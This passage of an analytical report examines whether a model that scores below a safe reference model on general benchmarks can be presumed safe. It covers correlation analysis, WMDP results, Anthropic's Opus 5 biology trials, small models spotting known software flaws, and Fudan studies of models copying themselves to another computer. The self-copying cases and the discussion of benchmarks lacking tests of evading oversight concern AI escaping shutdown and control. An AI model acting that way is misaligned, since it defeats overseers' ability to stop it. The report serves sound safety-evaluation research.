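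Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among models released from September 2024 on, when companies began to sell models that reason at length before answering. But the second figure comes from four models. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were random. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

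Krakauer's argument is weaker when he treats the negative correlations left after removing the first component as a sign of hidden specialisation. All five benchmarks have nearly equal weight in that component, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's average score. A model that scores above its own average on one test must then score below it on others. With five tests, this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, and his figure is −0.24. The correlations between particular benchmarks are more interesting than the average, because competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions were still positively correlated (0.59), as were school arithmetic and short programming problems (0.53).

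Other results also suggest smaller dimensions. Epoch AI's second component gives high weights to working in a simulated company and operating a computer, and negative weights to understanding images and very hard mathematics. Anthropic made the five models that scored highest on it and OpenAI made the five that scored lowest, hence the "Claudiness" of the title. The component was only borderline significant. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) used separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. These predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. However, only 6% of the cells in its table of test-takers and benchmarks had scores, and the statistical model needed added assumptions to produce one set of scales, such as that a new release in a series tends to improve on the last.

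The most direct test of premise 4 is prediction, since the argument infers an untested skill from tested ones. Krumdick and colleagues had a program choose 16 questions for each new model and then predict the model's scores on 112 other tasks. The average error was under 7 percentage points. That is impressive for so few questions, but the tasks all came from public benchmark collections and are probably more like one another than like planning a cyberattack. The main analysis also left out reasoning models. Even with a low average error, the predictions could be far off on a few tasks, and an unexpected dangerous skill would show up as one of those large errors.

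### Tests of hazardous knowledge

Ren and colleagues directly tested whether hazardous knowledge follows general ability, using the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help with weapons or cyberattacks. Across the chat models, general ability had a rank correlation of 0.88 with scores in biology, 0.86 in cybersecurity and 0.81 in chemistry. (Ren and colleagues report these as negative because they count a lower score as safer.) By the square-root rule, the 12 ordinary benchmarks in the same study had a typical correlation of about 0.84 with general ability. Hazardous knowledge therefore followed general ability about as closely as ordinary skills did, even though WMDP scores were not used to define general ability.

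The link also appears within families of models, where a developer uses similar data and methods at several sizes. Ruan and colleagues found that general ability rose steadily with the logarithm of training computation within each family. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion. It estimated dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on WMDP by its rate of compliance with harmful requests, and found that removing the safeguards increased this estimate more in larger models.

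Size may affect knowledge more than most other skills. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, analysed more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks and separated general ability from the skill specific to each test. A tenfold increase in parameters went with a rise of 1.05 on the scale for general ability and a further 0.52 on the scale specific to MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge. The other five specific scales moved by 0.13 or less. If hazardous knowledge behaves like academic knowledge, a smaller candidate is likely to have less of it, both because its general ability is lower and because it knows less than that ability alone would predict. This is good evidence for the candidate's safety in the common case where a company compares a small model with a larger, safe one from the same family.

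But WMDP measures only part of what an attacker needs. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes its questions as textbook-like and contrasts them with the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge that people usually pick up by doing the work. In the four-scale index, WMDP's biology and chemistry sections help define the scale for scientific knowledge, while long software projects and freelance jobs define a separate one. A real attack would probably need both kinds of ability. The same index lists a WMDP score of 43% for human chemistry experts and 81% for the best model, but this doesn't show that the model is better than the chemists at making a chemical weapon. The correlation for hazardous skill is therefore probably lower than the 0.8 to 0.9 for hazardous knowledge.

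Practical skill can also depend on how a developer trained the model. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' general scores with their results on biology protocols, the written procedures for experiments. Reasoning models frequently did better on the protocols than standard models with similar general scores. If the candidate is a reasoning model and the reference is a stronger standard model, comparing their general scores therefore tends to understate the candidate's risk.

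### The chance that the weaker model is more dangerous

A simple model shows how much these correlations support the inference. Let g be a model's general ability and h its level of some hazard skill, both in standard deviations from the average model. Then

h = ρg + √(1 − ρ²)s

where ρ is the correlation between the hazard skill and general ability, and s is the part of the skill specific to that model, also in standard deviations. A model with a high s is better at the hazard than its general ability predicts, which is one form of an uneven profile. The square root keeps the overall spread of h at 1.

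Suppose the reference leads the candidate by Δ in general ability. On average this puts it ahead by ρΔ in the hazard skill. The candidate overtakes it only if its advantage in s is large enough to make up the difference. If r is the correlation between the two models' values of s, the difference between those values has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − r)). Assuming bell curves throughout, the chance that the weaker model has the stronger hazard skill is

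Φ(−ρΔ / √(2(1 − ρ²)(1 − r)))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| ρ | Lead in general ability (Δ) | Unrelated models (r = 0) | Closely related models (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7% | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 39% | 26% |
| 0.7 | 2 | 8% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 1 | 24% | 6% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 44% | 38% |

The inference that a weaker model is also safe depends heavily on how far the safe model leads. With a lead of 0.2, the inference is not much better than a coin toss for unrelated models, even when the hazard closely follows general ability.

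Among the chat models Ren and colleagues tested, one standard deviation is about 2.9 points on their scale. Llama 3 70B scored 4.58 and Llama 3 8B scored 1.10, a gap of about 1.2 standard deviations. Mixtral 8x22B, from another company, scored 4.85, only 0.09 standard deviations above Llama 3 70B. If ρ = 0.86, the figure for cybersecurity knowledge, and r = 0, the chance of a reversal is about 8% for the two Llama models and 46% for Mixtral and Llama 3 70B. The two Llama models are also closely related, which would lower their chance of a reversal further.

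Leads near the frontier are often small and hard to measure. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on the 107 questions of the Virology Capabilities Test that need no images. The five leading models all scored about 60%, within one percentage point of each other. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference between two models is nearly 7 points, so this test can't show which of the five is strongest in virology. General rankings are also less reliable at the top. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor instead of the average score, only one of the models in the top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of them stayed in the top tenth.

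Even the size of Δ depends partly on the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the basis for Epoch AI's capability index, places models and benchmarks on one scale by assuming a particular relation between ability and score. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the intervals on such scales come from the modelling assumptions, so a lead of one unit need not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. This is a good reason not to take a figure like 7% too literally. It remains broadly true on any reasonable scale that large leads are reassuring and small ones are not.

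The table also shows that shared lineage makes a reversal less likely. When ρ = 0.7 and Δ = 1, an r of 0.8 cuts its probability to a quarter. Nobody has measured r for pairs of models, but it is probably well above zero for two models from the same company. Anthropic's models cluster at one end of Epoch AI's second component and OpenAI's at the other, which is some evidence for this. A model made by further training the reference model, as the draft EU code seemed to envisage, should have an even higher r.

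A verdict of "safe" usually covers several hazards, and the candidate must not overtake the safe model on any of them. Suppose there are four hazards, as in the EU code, each with its own independent s. With ρ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and r = 0, the chance that the candidate leads on at least one hazard rises from 7% with a single hazard to 26% with four. With ρ = 0.7, it rises from 24% to 67%. Assuming independence is pessimistic, because a model that is unusually good at planning would probably be more capable on several hazards at once.

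Benchmark dominance should be somewhat stronger evidence of safety than these figures suggest, because they use only the difference in general ability. A reference model that leads on all twenty varied benchmarks also leads on the smaller dimensions they measure, such as long practical tasks. If a hazard depends on one of these dimensions, dominance rules out part of the advantage in s that the weaker model could have, while a lower average would not. If Google's phrase "less capable" referred to an average, it would lack this support.

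### Overtaking the reference and crossing the threshold

A candidate can overtake the reference without being dangerous. If ρ = 0.7, the reference has g = 1, and an unrelated candidate has g = 0, the candidate has a 24% chance of overtaking the reference on the hazard skill. But if the danger threshold is h = 1.5, the candidate has only a 1.8% chance of crossing it, because an average model would need an exceptionally high s to reach it.

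The 1.8% figure depends only on ρ, the candidate's general ability and the position of the threshold, not on the reference. If a company knew all three and r were 0, learning that the reference was safe would add no information, so the company could just as well argue directly from the candidate's own scores.

A reference model is useful because nobody knows these quantities well. If a fully tested model stayed below the threshold, that is evidence that models with its level of general ability do not usually have the dangerous skill. One such model is weak evidence, and ten would be much better. A regulator with hazard test results for many models could use them to estimate how the dangerous skill varies with general ability, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose for uplift, instead of relying on a single comparison.

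Shared lineage makes a single reference much more informative, provided that the company measured the reference's hazard skill and not just whether it passed. Suppose the reference in this example has a measured hazard skill of 0.5, far below the threshold, and r is 0.8. The candidate's chance of crossing the threshold falls from 1.8% to about 1 in 19,000. A reference with a skill of 1.4, just below the threshold, would also be judged "safe", but the candidate's chance would fall only to 1.4%.

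The figure of 1 in 19,000 is not very reliable because it comes from the far tail of an assumed bell curve. Real models can be much more uneven than a bell curve allows, especially if a developer trained one for a special purpose. But the contrast between the two references should hold for other reasonable curves too. This contrast is the main reason to prefer a reference with a wide safety margin, even if another model's general scores are closer to the candidate's.

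### Why general ability might not carry over to hazards

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving a model improves it at everything. In the "contingent" world, the skills are separate, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

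The difference matters a great deal for premise 4. In the deep world, dangerous skills would rise with general ability, and the correlation between them should hold for new models and new hazards. In the contingent world, the correlation would depend on what developers choose to work on. Few customers ask for help with pathogens, so skill with pathogens could stop tracking general ability as soon as a company trained a model for laboratory work. Hacking skill would be more likely to keep tracking it, because companies invest heavily in coding, which uses many of the same skills.

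Epoch AI sees Anthropic's distinctive profile as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on practical coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. The WMDP results point the other way, since hazardous knowledge rose with general ability even though developers had no commercial reason to teach it. But this may simply be because models learn from text that includes a good deal of biology and chemistry, and larger models remember more of it. That would explain why textbook knowledge of hazards follows general ability, but it would not guarantee that the practical skill of carrying out an attack does too.

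Developers can also deliberately separate dangerous skills from general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a method of unlearning, which alters a trained model to remove particular knowledge. The method lowered models' WMDP scores while largely preserving their general abilities. A lower score does not prove that the knowledge is permanently gone. But if the method works, the treated model becomes safer and less useful as a reference for judging other models.

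Suppose a company uses unlearning to remove hazardous biology knowledge from its flagship model, judges the flagship safe, and then releases a weaker model without the same treatment. The flagship still leads on every general benchmark. In the formula, unlearning lowers s for the reference (the flagship) but not for the candidate (the weaker model). With ρ = 0.9, Δ = 1 and r = 0, lowering it by two standard deviations raises the chance of a reversal from 7% to 48%. The company could avoid this problem by using the flagship's hazard results from before unlearning.

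### Hazards that the benchmarks leave out

The choice of benchmarks matters most when a hazard depends on skills specific to it. A general benchmark helps estimate general ability (g), but only a test that uses some of those specific skills can reveal a high level of them (s). The relevant tests therefore differ between hazards. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that graduate-level biology exams and reliable instruction-following might predict biological uplift, while coding ability and tests of writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) would be better for cyberattacks.

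Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (*Bench-2-CoP*, 2025) measured how much of the EU code's list of risky capabilities and tendencies common benchmarks cover. They chose five benchmarks from those that five large developers reported, and added Humanity's Last Exam. The six contain 194,955 questions. After checking an AI model against 597 questions that people had labelled, they used it to sort the questions by the capability or tendency each one tests.

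None of the questions tested a model's ability to evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research on its own. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, leaving about 7% for everything else. Having many questions does not prevent such gaps, and nearly 90% of the questions here came from two benchmarks, one of academic knowledge and one of social bias.

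The result weakens the inference less than it first appears to. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics tests because they saw little direct relevance to safety, but coding is clearly relevant to automated AI research and probably to self-copying. They did not include the specialised hacking tests that developers now run either, or tests of machine-learning engineering like the one in Google's 2026 model cards. A benchmark can also be informative about a hazard without containing any questions about it. For example, a test of command-line use is informative about self-copying, because a model that cannot use a command line cannot copy itself to another server.

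For these three capabilities, a company using the six benchmarks would be relying entirely on the correlation with general ability. Nobody knows ρ for evading oversight, because calculating it would require good tests of that skill. If the company had such tests, it could run them on the candidate directly. One could guess ρ from similar skills. In Epoch AI's data, individual benchmarks had correlations with its general index from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. For Δ = 1 and unrelated models, the chance of a reversal would be about 7% at the median correlation, 36% at the lowest and under 1% at the highest. These chances are slightly too low, because each benchmark is part of the index, which raises its correlation with it.

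### Skills that get worse as models improve

So far ρ has been positive, but a few skills fall as models grow, and a weaker model is more likely to be better at these. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) describes 11 such tasks, collected through a public contest. In one, the model is instructed to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word. A larger model has memorised the original more firmly, so it is more likely to ignore the instruction and write the usual ending. Other tasks contain an easier question that distracts the model from the real one, or examples that are correct but misleading.

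Many of these declines reversed in larger models. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei and colleagues ran the same 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Scores kept falling on only four tasks, while on six they fell at first and then rose.

If a dangerous skill is U-shaped, falling and then rising with general ability, the dominance inference can be right or wrong depending on the reference model. Suppose a small model scores 60 on a test of the skill, a medium one 40 and a large one 70. Inferring that the small model is less dangerous than the reference would be correct if the reference were the large model but wrong if it were the medium one, even if the medium model beat the small one on every ordinary benchmark.

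Reasoning for longer can also make a single model less accurate. Gema and colleagues showed this on several tasks in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). When they surrounded simple counting questions with irrelevant numbers, Claude models became more distracted the longer they reasoned. A company that tests a reference model only at its highest reasoning setting could therefore underestimate its ability on some tasks.

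These studies are weak evidence about dangerous skills. The researchers were looking for exceptions, so their results show that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Most of the tasks also mislead the stronger model with a familiar pattern or a distraction. Designing a pathogen or breaking into a network is long and difficult, more like the tasks on which larger models usually improve. The available scores on hazard tests, such as WMDP, rise with general ability.

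Chess is a clearer example of a difficult skill that a weaker model had and stronger ones apparently lacked. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a text instead of holding a conversation. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher estimated that, when given the written moves of a game, it played at an Elo rating of about 1,750, the level of a good club player. OpenAI's chat models, including the generally much stronger GPT-4, played worse. In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight reported that the old model could beat the chess program Stockfish at its lowest setting, while newer ones, including GPT-4o, played terribly.

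One proposed cause of the difference is training data. OpenAI has said that the chess games in GPT-4's training data came only from players rated 1,800 or higher, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have learned from a similar collection. Another proposed cause is that training a model for conversation damages its ability to continue a list of moves, or just makes that ability harder to elicit. Dynomight later got much better chess from GPT-4o by giving it a few examples and making it repeat all the previous moves before choosing the next one. At least part of the difference therefore came from how GPT-4o was prompted, and its first results understated its ability.

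## Weaker general models that showed a risky skill

Besides chess, some models have done unexpectedly well at skills that could contribute to severe harm. The best-documented cases concern biology, hacking and self-copying. In each, a model that was supposed to be weaker seemed to match or beat a stronger one. How much each case proves depends largely on whether anyone gave both models the same test.

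### Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5

Anthropic compared Claude Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5 on misalignment, but with Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model, on chemical and biological weapons. It concluded that Opus 5 did not advance the frontier in chemical and biological weapons, and therefore ran only automated biology tests. It left out all expensive tests with human participants, including uplift trials and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from a model.

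The automated tests did not show that Opus 5 was weaker than Mythos 5. On a version of the Virology Capabilities Test with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. The older Opus 4.8 scored 0.47, and human experts averaged 0.22. Opus 5's lead of 0.03 would be only about one standard error even on a 500-question test. Anthropic also reported the highest score from several versions of Opus 5 saved during training. This is a sensible way to estimate a model's best performance, but picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result a little. The virology result is better evidence that the two models are about equal than that Opus 5 is ahead.

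Anthropic ran two further tests with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, a model received a set of RNA sequences with measured scores but no explanation of what the scores meant. It had to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that would score highly. Each model made eight attempts, with a two-hour limit on its use of tools. Opus 5's design scores had a higher median than Mythos 5's and varied less between attempts, and its median prediction was also better. In one attempt, Opus 5 predicted the properties of the best sequences more accurately than the best of 57 human participants.

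In the other test, the models had to predict which altered versions of a virus's protein shell would still assemble. The virus is harmless and is used to carry genes in gene therapy. Anthropic ran the test under five conditions, varying the data and software available to the models, and Opus 5 matched or beat Mythos 5 in all five.

In a longer version of the RNA task, Anthropic gave each model eight graded reports from earlier attempts by Mythos Preview and up to 24 hours to improve on them. Opus 5 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on every measure except one.

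Results outside biology were also mixed.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general capability index | 162.1 | 161.3 |
| Virology test with images (share correct) | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Speeding up the training of a language model, harder version (times faster) | 14.2 | 8.4 |
| Writing a new compiler (% of complex tests passed) | 80.9 | 85.3 |
| Working attacks built on a browser component | 99 | 132 |

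Neither model is better than the other on everything in this list. Anthropic describes their scores on the general index as statistically indistinguishable, with 95% confidence intervals of 158.0 to 167.3 for Opus 5 and 157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5. Anthropic had a much better case for calling Opus 5 weaker at hacking, a skill it had not deliberately trained the model in.

### How Anthropic ranked Opus 5 lower

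Anthropic still concluded that Opus 5 was less able than Mythos 5 to replace the specialists needed to develop a new weapon, the ability that defines Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. The company had noticed that Opus 5 tended to get stuck checking its own work exhaustively, sometimes until it ran out of time, and that it spent too much effort on minor details.

Anthropic's main example was a trial in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design project by itself. The goal was to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to another that is nearly identical. Mythos 5 ran the project once and delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 ran it twice, at different effort settings. In one run, it gave up on avoiding the second protein and delivered 17 unranked designs. In the other, it delivered nothing and produced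 no output for the last eight hours.

Three runs are very few, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not run these experiments at scale. If the two models were equally good and exactly one of the three runs succeeded, the successful run would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. The final version of Opus 5 may also behave differently from the early one.

Another weakness is that the trial was not among the five biology evaluations that Anthropic lists for Opus 5 and had no stated pass mark. Mythos 5 was not clearly ahead on the listed evaluations, so the ranking rested on the trial and the observed weaknesses. A company that looks for a test on which its new model does worse will usually find one. The trial would have been more convincing if Anthropic had committed beforehand to a long task, a number of runs and a rule for interpreting the result.

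Evidence also suggests that Anthropic was not simply looking for a convenient answer. It discussed the shortcomings of time-limited tests when it released Fable 5, before it had these scores. It also added new measures for the RNA task because they separated recent models better, and if anything these measures favoured Opus 5.

The best argument for the trial is that it resembles the hazard more closely than a virology quiz does. Developing a new weapon would take a long series of open-ended decisions with no answer key, and a model that cannot finish a project would be a poor substitute for a specialist. The longer RNA task also supports Anthropic's ranking. But length alone does not explain the difference, because Opus 5 did at least as well as Mythos 5 on the virus-shell task, which also allowed up to 24 hours. Anthropic says Opus 5 excels at well-defined tasks whose results are easy to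 check.

A human partner might make up for much of this weakness by noticing when Opus 5 was stuck and telling it to move on. The trial tested each model alone, so it provides little evidence about how much either would help a competent team. Anthropic argues that automated tests may miss how models perform in real research, which is a good reason to run trials with people. Yet it used its ranking of the two models to justify skipping those trials, which would have been the best check on that ranking.

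Anthropic may well be right that Mythos 5 is better at long scientific projects. Skipping human tests matters less for known weapons, because Anthropic already treats Opus 5 as past that threshold and protects it accordingly. For new weapons, three runs and the staff's impressions of the model are weak support for skipping the tests.

### Small models and the flaws found by Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model had found software flaws including a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler 27-year-old one in another operating system, OpenBSD. Within days, the security company AISLE reported that small, publicly downloadable models could recognise some of the same flaws.

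Fort, AISLE's founder, describes the tests in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. He cut out the piece of code that contained each flaw and asked the models to assess it without tools. All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time. On the OpenBSD flaw, gpt-oss-120b recovered the whole publicly known analysis, and Kimi K2 recovered part of it.

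Fort also used a short piece of code that looks vulnerable but is safe. After publication, a reader pointed out that gpt-oss-20b still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then tested six of the models on the flawed and repaired versions, three times each.

| Model | Recognised the safe code | Recognised the FreeBSD flaw | Grade on the OpenBSD flaw | Recognised the repaired FreeBSD code (out of 3) |
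|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | No | Yes | A+ | 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Yes | Yes | C | 0 |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | Yes | A− | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Yes | B− | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | Yes | F | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No | Yes | B+ | not reported |

The ranking changes from column to column. Qwen3 32B rated the severity of the FreeBSD flaw perfectly but called the flawed OpenBSD code robust. Many large commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, misjudged the safe code, although OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 judged it correctly. This is good evidence that a model can be good at one hacking task and bad at another. But each column is based on a single piece of code, so different code might produce a different ranking.

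The tests are much weaker evidence that small models can match Mythos Preview. Fort did not give Mythos Preview the same questions. Even if he had, a test that all eight small models pass could not have shown that it was better than they were. He also did the hardest part of the search himself by choosing the code, and he told the models how the FreeBSD code was used. He acknowledges that his wording may have encouraged them to report a flaw.

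The false alarms are a serious problem, because recognising a flaw is not very useful if a model reports flaws almost everywhere. In Fort's repeat test, the six models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the original FreeBSD code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. Suppose that one function in 1,000 is flawed, and a model reports every flawed function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Someone would have to check about 667 reports to find the one real flaw. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower on ordinary code, since repaired code looks very much like the flawed original.

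Fort also did not test a complete attack. He asked the models how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but did not have them build or run anything. He says the tests do not show that open models can find and exploit the flaw by themselves. AISLE builds the systems that surround models, so it has a commercial interest in his conclusion that those systems matter more than the model.

### What happened when models had to search

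Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models on the same two flaws with less help, using eight runs each. No model gave a fully correct answer when it had to search the whole file. The models did much better when given only the relevant function. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and the open model Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven out of eight.

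Semgrep also found that the models' ranking depended on the flaw. In the whole-file test, Qwen 3.6-plus pointed to the right part of the OpenBSD code in all eight runs, though that was its main finding in only one. Opus 4.6 never pointed there. On FreeBSD, Opus 4.6 pointed to the right part in seven runs, always after suggesting something else first, and Qwen pointed to it in one. Semgrep has a commercial interest too, since it sells code-scanning software, but it and AISLE disagreed about how much the small models could do.

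David and Gervais (2026) ran a more controlled academic test in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They gave each model three attempts at each of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, providing the right files and tools for reading them but no description of the flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of its 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to the much older Opus 4, so the result may not represent the newer model.

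Kimi K2 had recognised the FreeBSD flaw and most of the OpenBSD one in Fort's tests. When it had to search the files itself, it found neither flaw in three attempts at each, although it suggested more possible flaws than either of the other models. Its earlier success therefore depended heavily on someone choosing the code for it to examine.

Fort replied with a larger experiment in *System Over Model*, which describes a program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model and then has the model review its own findings several times. In a test on the file with the FreeBSD flaw, six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and raised a false alarm about the repaired version in only 1 of 18. This partly answers both objections, though much of the improvement probably came from the program, and so from better elicitation.

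Fort then used gpt-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time, to scan about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. Hundreds of reports survived the automatic review. Fort examined the 30 to 40 most promising with coding assistants, and some were real, previously unreported flaws. A FreeBSD maintainer publicly confirmed one. A weak model can therefore help find new flaws in important software without being told where to look. But Fort does not report that any model found the subtler OpenBSD flaw this way, and people, and possibly stronger models, did the final checking.

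Mythos did poorly in a later comparison. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* covers a class of flaw in which a website fails to check whether users may see the records they request. Mythos ranked 15th out of 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws found. An open model found a larger share and gave a smaller share of false alarms. This looks more like a reversal than any of Fort's results, but the conditions were unequal. Semgrep used an AI judge to score Mythos and exact matching to score the others. Mythos was also running inside a security product that looks for many kinds of flaws at once.

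### Open models on broader hacking tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used a much wider range of tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares open models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. It uses 70 short hacking tasks, from beginner to expert level, and simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack.

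On the short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. On the main simulated network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore put the open models four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

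These results fit the idea that hacking skill rises with general ability, as do scores on a test of how far models get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for GLM-5.2. The small models in Fort's tests could recognise a selected flaw, but the large differences between models appear when they have to exploit one.

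Task length also matters. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated network. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular attributes the remaining gap between open and closed models more to difficulty sustaining a long operation than to a lack of basic knowledge. Anthropic made a similar argument about Opus 5 in biology. The argument has better support in cybersecurity, because AISI ran each model ten times on the simulated network.

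AISI warns that it did not optimise its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also had few simulated networks, and none of them had active defenders. The weaker model's lower price could narrow the gap further. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, so the price of one Opus 4.5 run would cover about 70 V4-Pro runs. If each run had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of the 70 would succeed 97% of the time. Repeated runs would help much less if the model kept getting stuck at the same step.

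Later results did not reverse the order. A joint assessment by the institute and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) placed the Chinese model Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for the newer GLM-5.3 on a combined index.

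When the frontier is moving fast, a lag of only months can mean a large difference in skill. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) covers a harder simulated network with stronger security. Both models named in the title solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

Weaker models can still be dangerous even when the order is preserved. The two institutes judged Kimi K3 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. AISI's results support the claim that a weaker model is usually less dangerous than a stronger one, but they cannot show that the weaker model is below a danger threshold, especially when the stronger one is far above it.

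### Models that copied themselves

A model that can copy itself to another computer might be harder to shut down. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their models on steps towards self-copying and reported that the models could complete few of them. Researchers at Fudan University then reported that weaker models could complete the whole process.

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to a program that let it run commands on a computer holding its own parameters and code, and told it to replicate itself there. An attempt counted as a success if a separate copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Qwen in 9 of 10, without human help. On a coding leaderboard, the two models ranked on average more than ten places below OpenAI's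 o1 and Google's Gemini 1.0.

The larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), covered 32 models with ten attempts each. The task was harder because the model had to log in to a service, obtain a separate virtual computer, transfer its files there, install missing software and start the copy. Eleven models succeeded at least once, although some passages of the paper give the number as nine. Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 32B both succeeded in 70% of attempts. Qwen2.5 14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30%.

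In this study, models with higher average scores on LiveBench, a set of general benchmarks, were generally better at copying themselves. Across 32 models, the correlation between average score and success rate was 0.69 (95% confidence interval roughly 0.46 to 0.84), and no model with an average below 39 succeeded. This supports the looser version of premise 4, but a correlation of this size allows many exceptions. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model did as well as one almost four times its size.

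The comparison with o1 and Gemini differs because Pan and colleagues did not give those models the task. Their reason was that the parameters of o1 and Gemini are on company servers. A copy of the surrounding program would still depend on the original model and would stop working if the company shut that model down.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also given their models a different task, asking them to install Mistral 7B, a small open model, and to complete other separate steps. The software around the models differed too, because Pan and colleagues had added more detailed planning instructions. They suspect that the companies' tests failed to draw out what the models could do. If so, the stronger models may also have been able to complete the process, in which case there was no reversal.

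Researchers could compare the models fairly by giving each one the same open model and program and asking it to set up a working copy on another machine. This would test the technical skill without requiring access to the closed models' parameters.

It is also unclear how dangerous the demonstrated skill was. Pan and colleagues supplied the login details, the computing power and a folder with everything the model had to copy, and no security team was trying to stop it. Much of the task was ordinary system administration, while a real escape might also require a model to steal its own parameters, pay for computers and avoid detection. Pan and colleagues treat obtaining resources as a separate ability, but argue that a model could be given access to other machines in ordinary use. Their results show that the models could complete a long technical task that matters for this risk, but not that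 they could keep themselves running outside a laboratory.

Even so, if a company had concluded that o1 couldn't copy itself because it failed OpenAI's tests, and had then inferred the same about the weaker Qwen2.5 72B, it would have been wrong about Qwen. The mistake could have been the conclusion about o1, even if o1 was better than Qwen at everything.

### Sorting the cases

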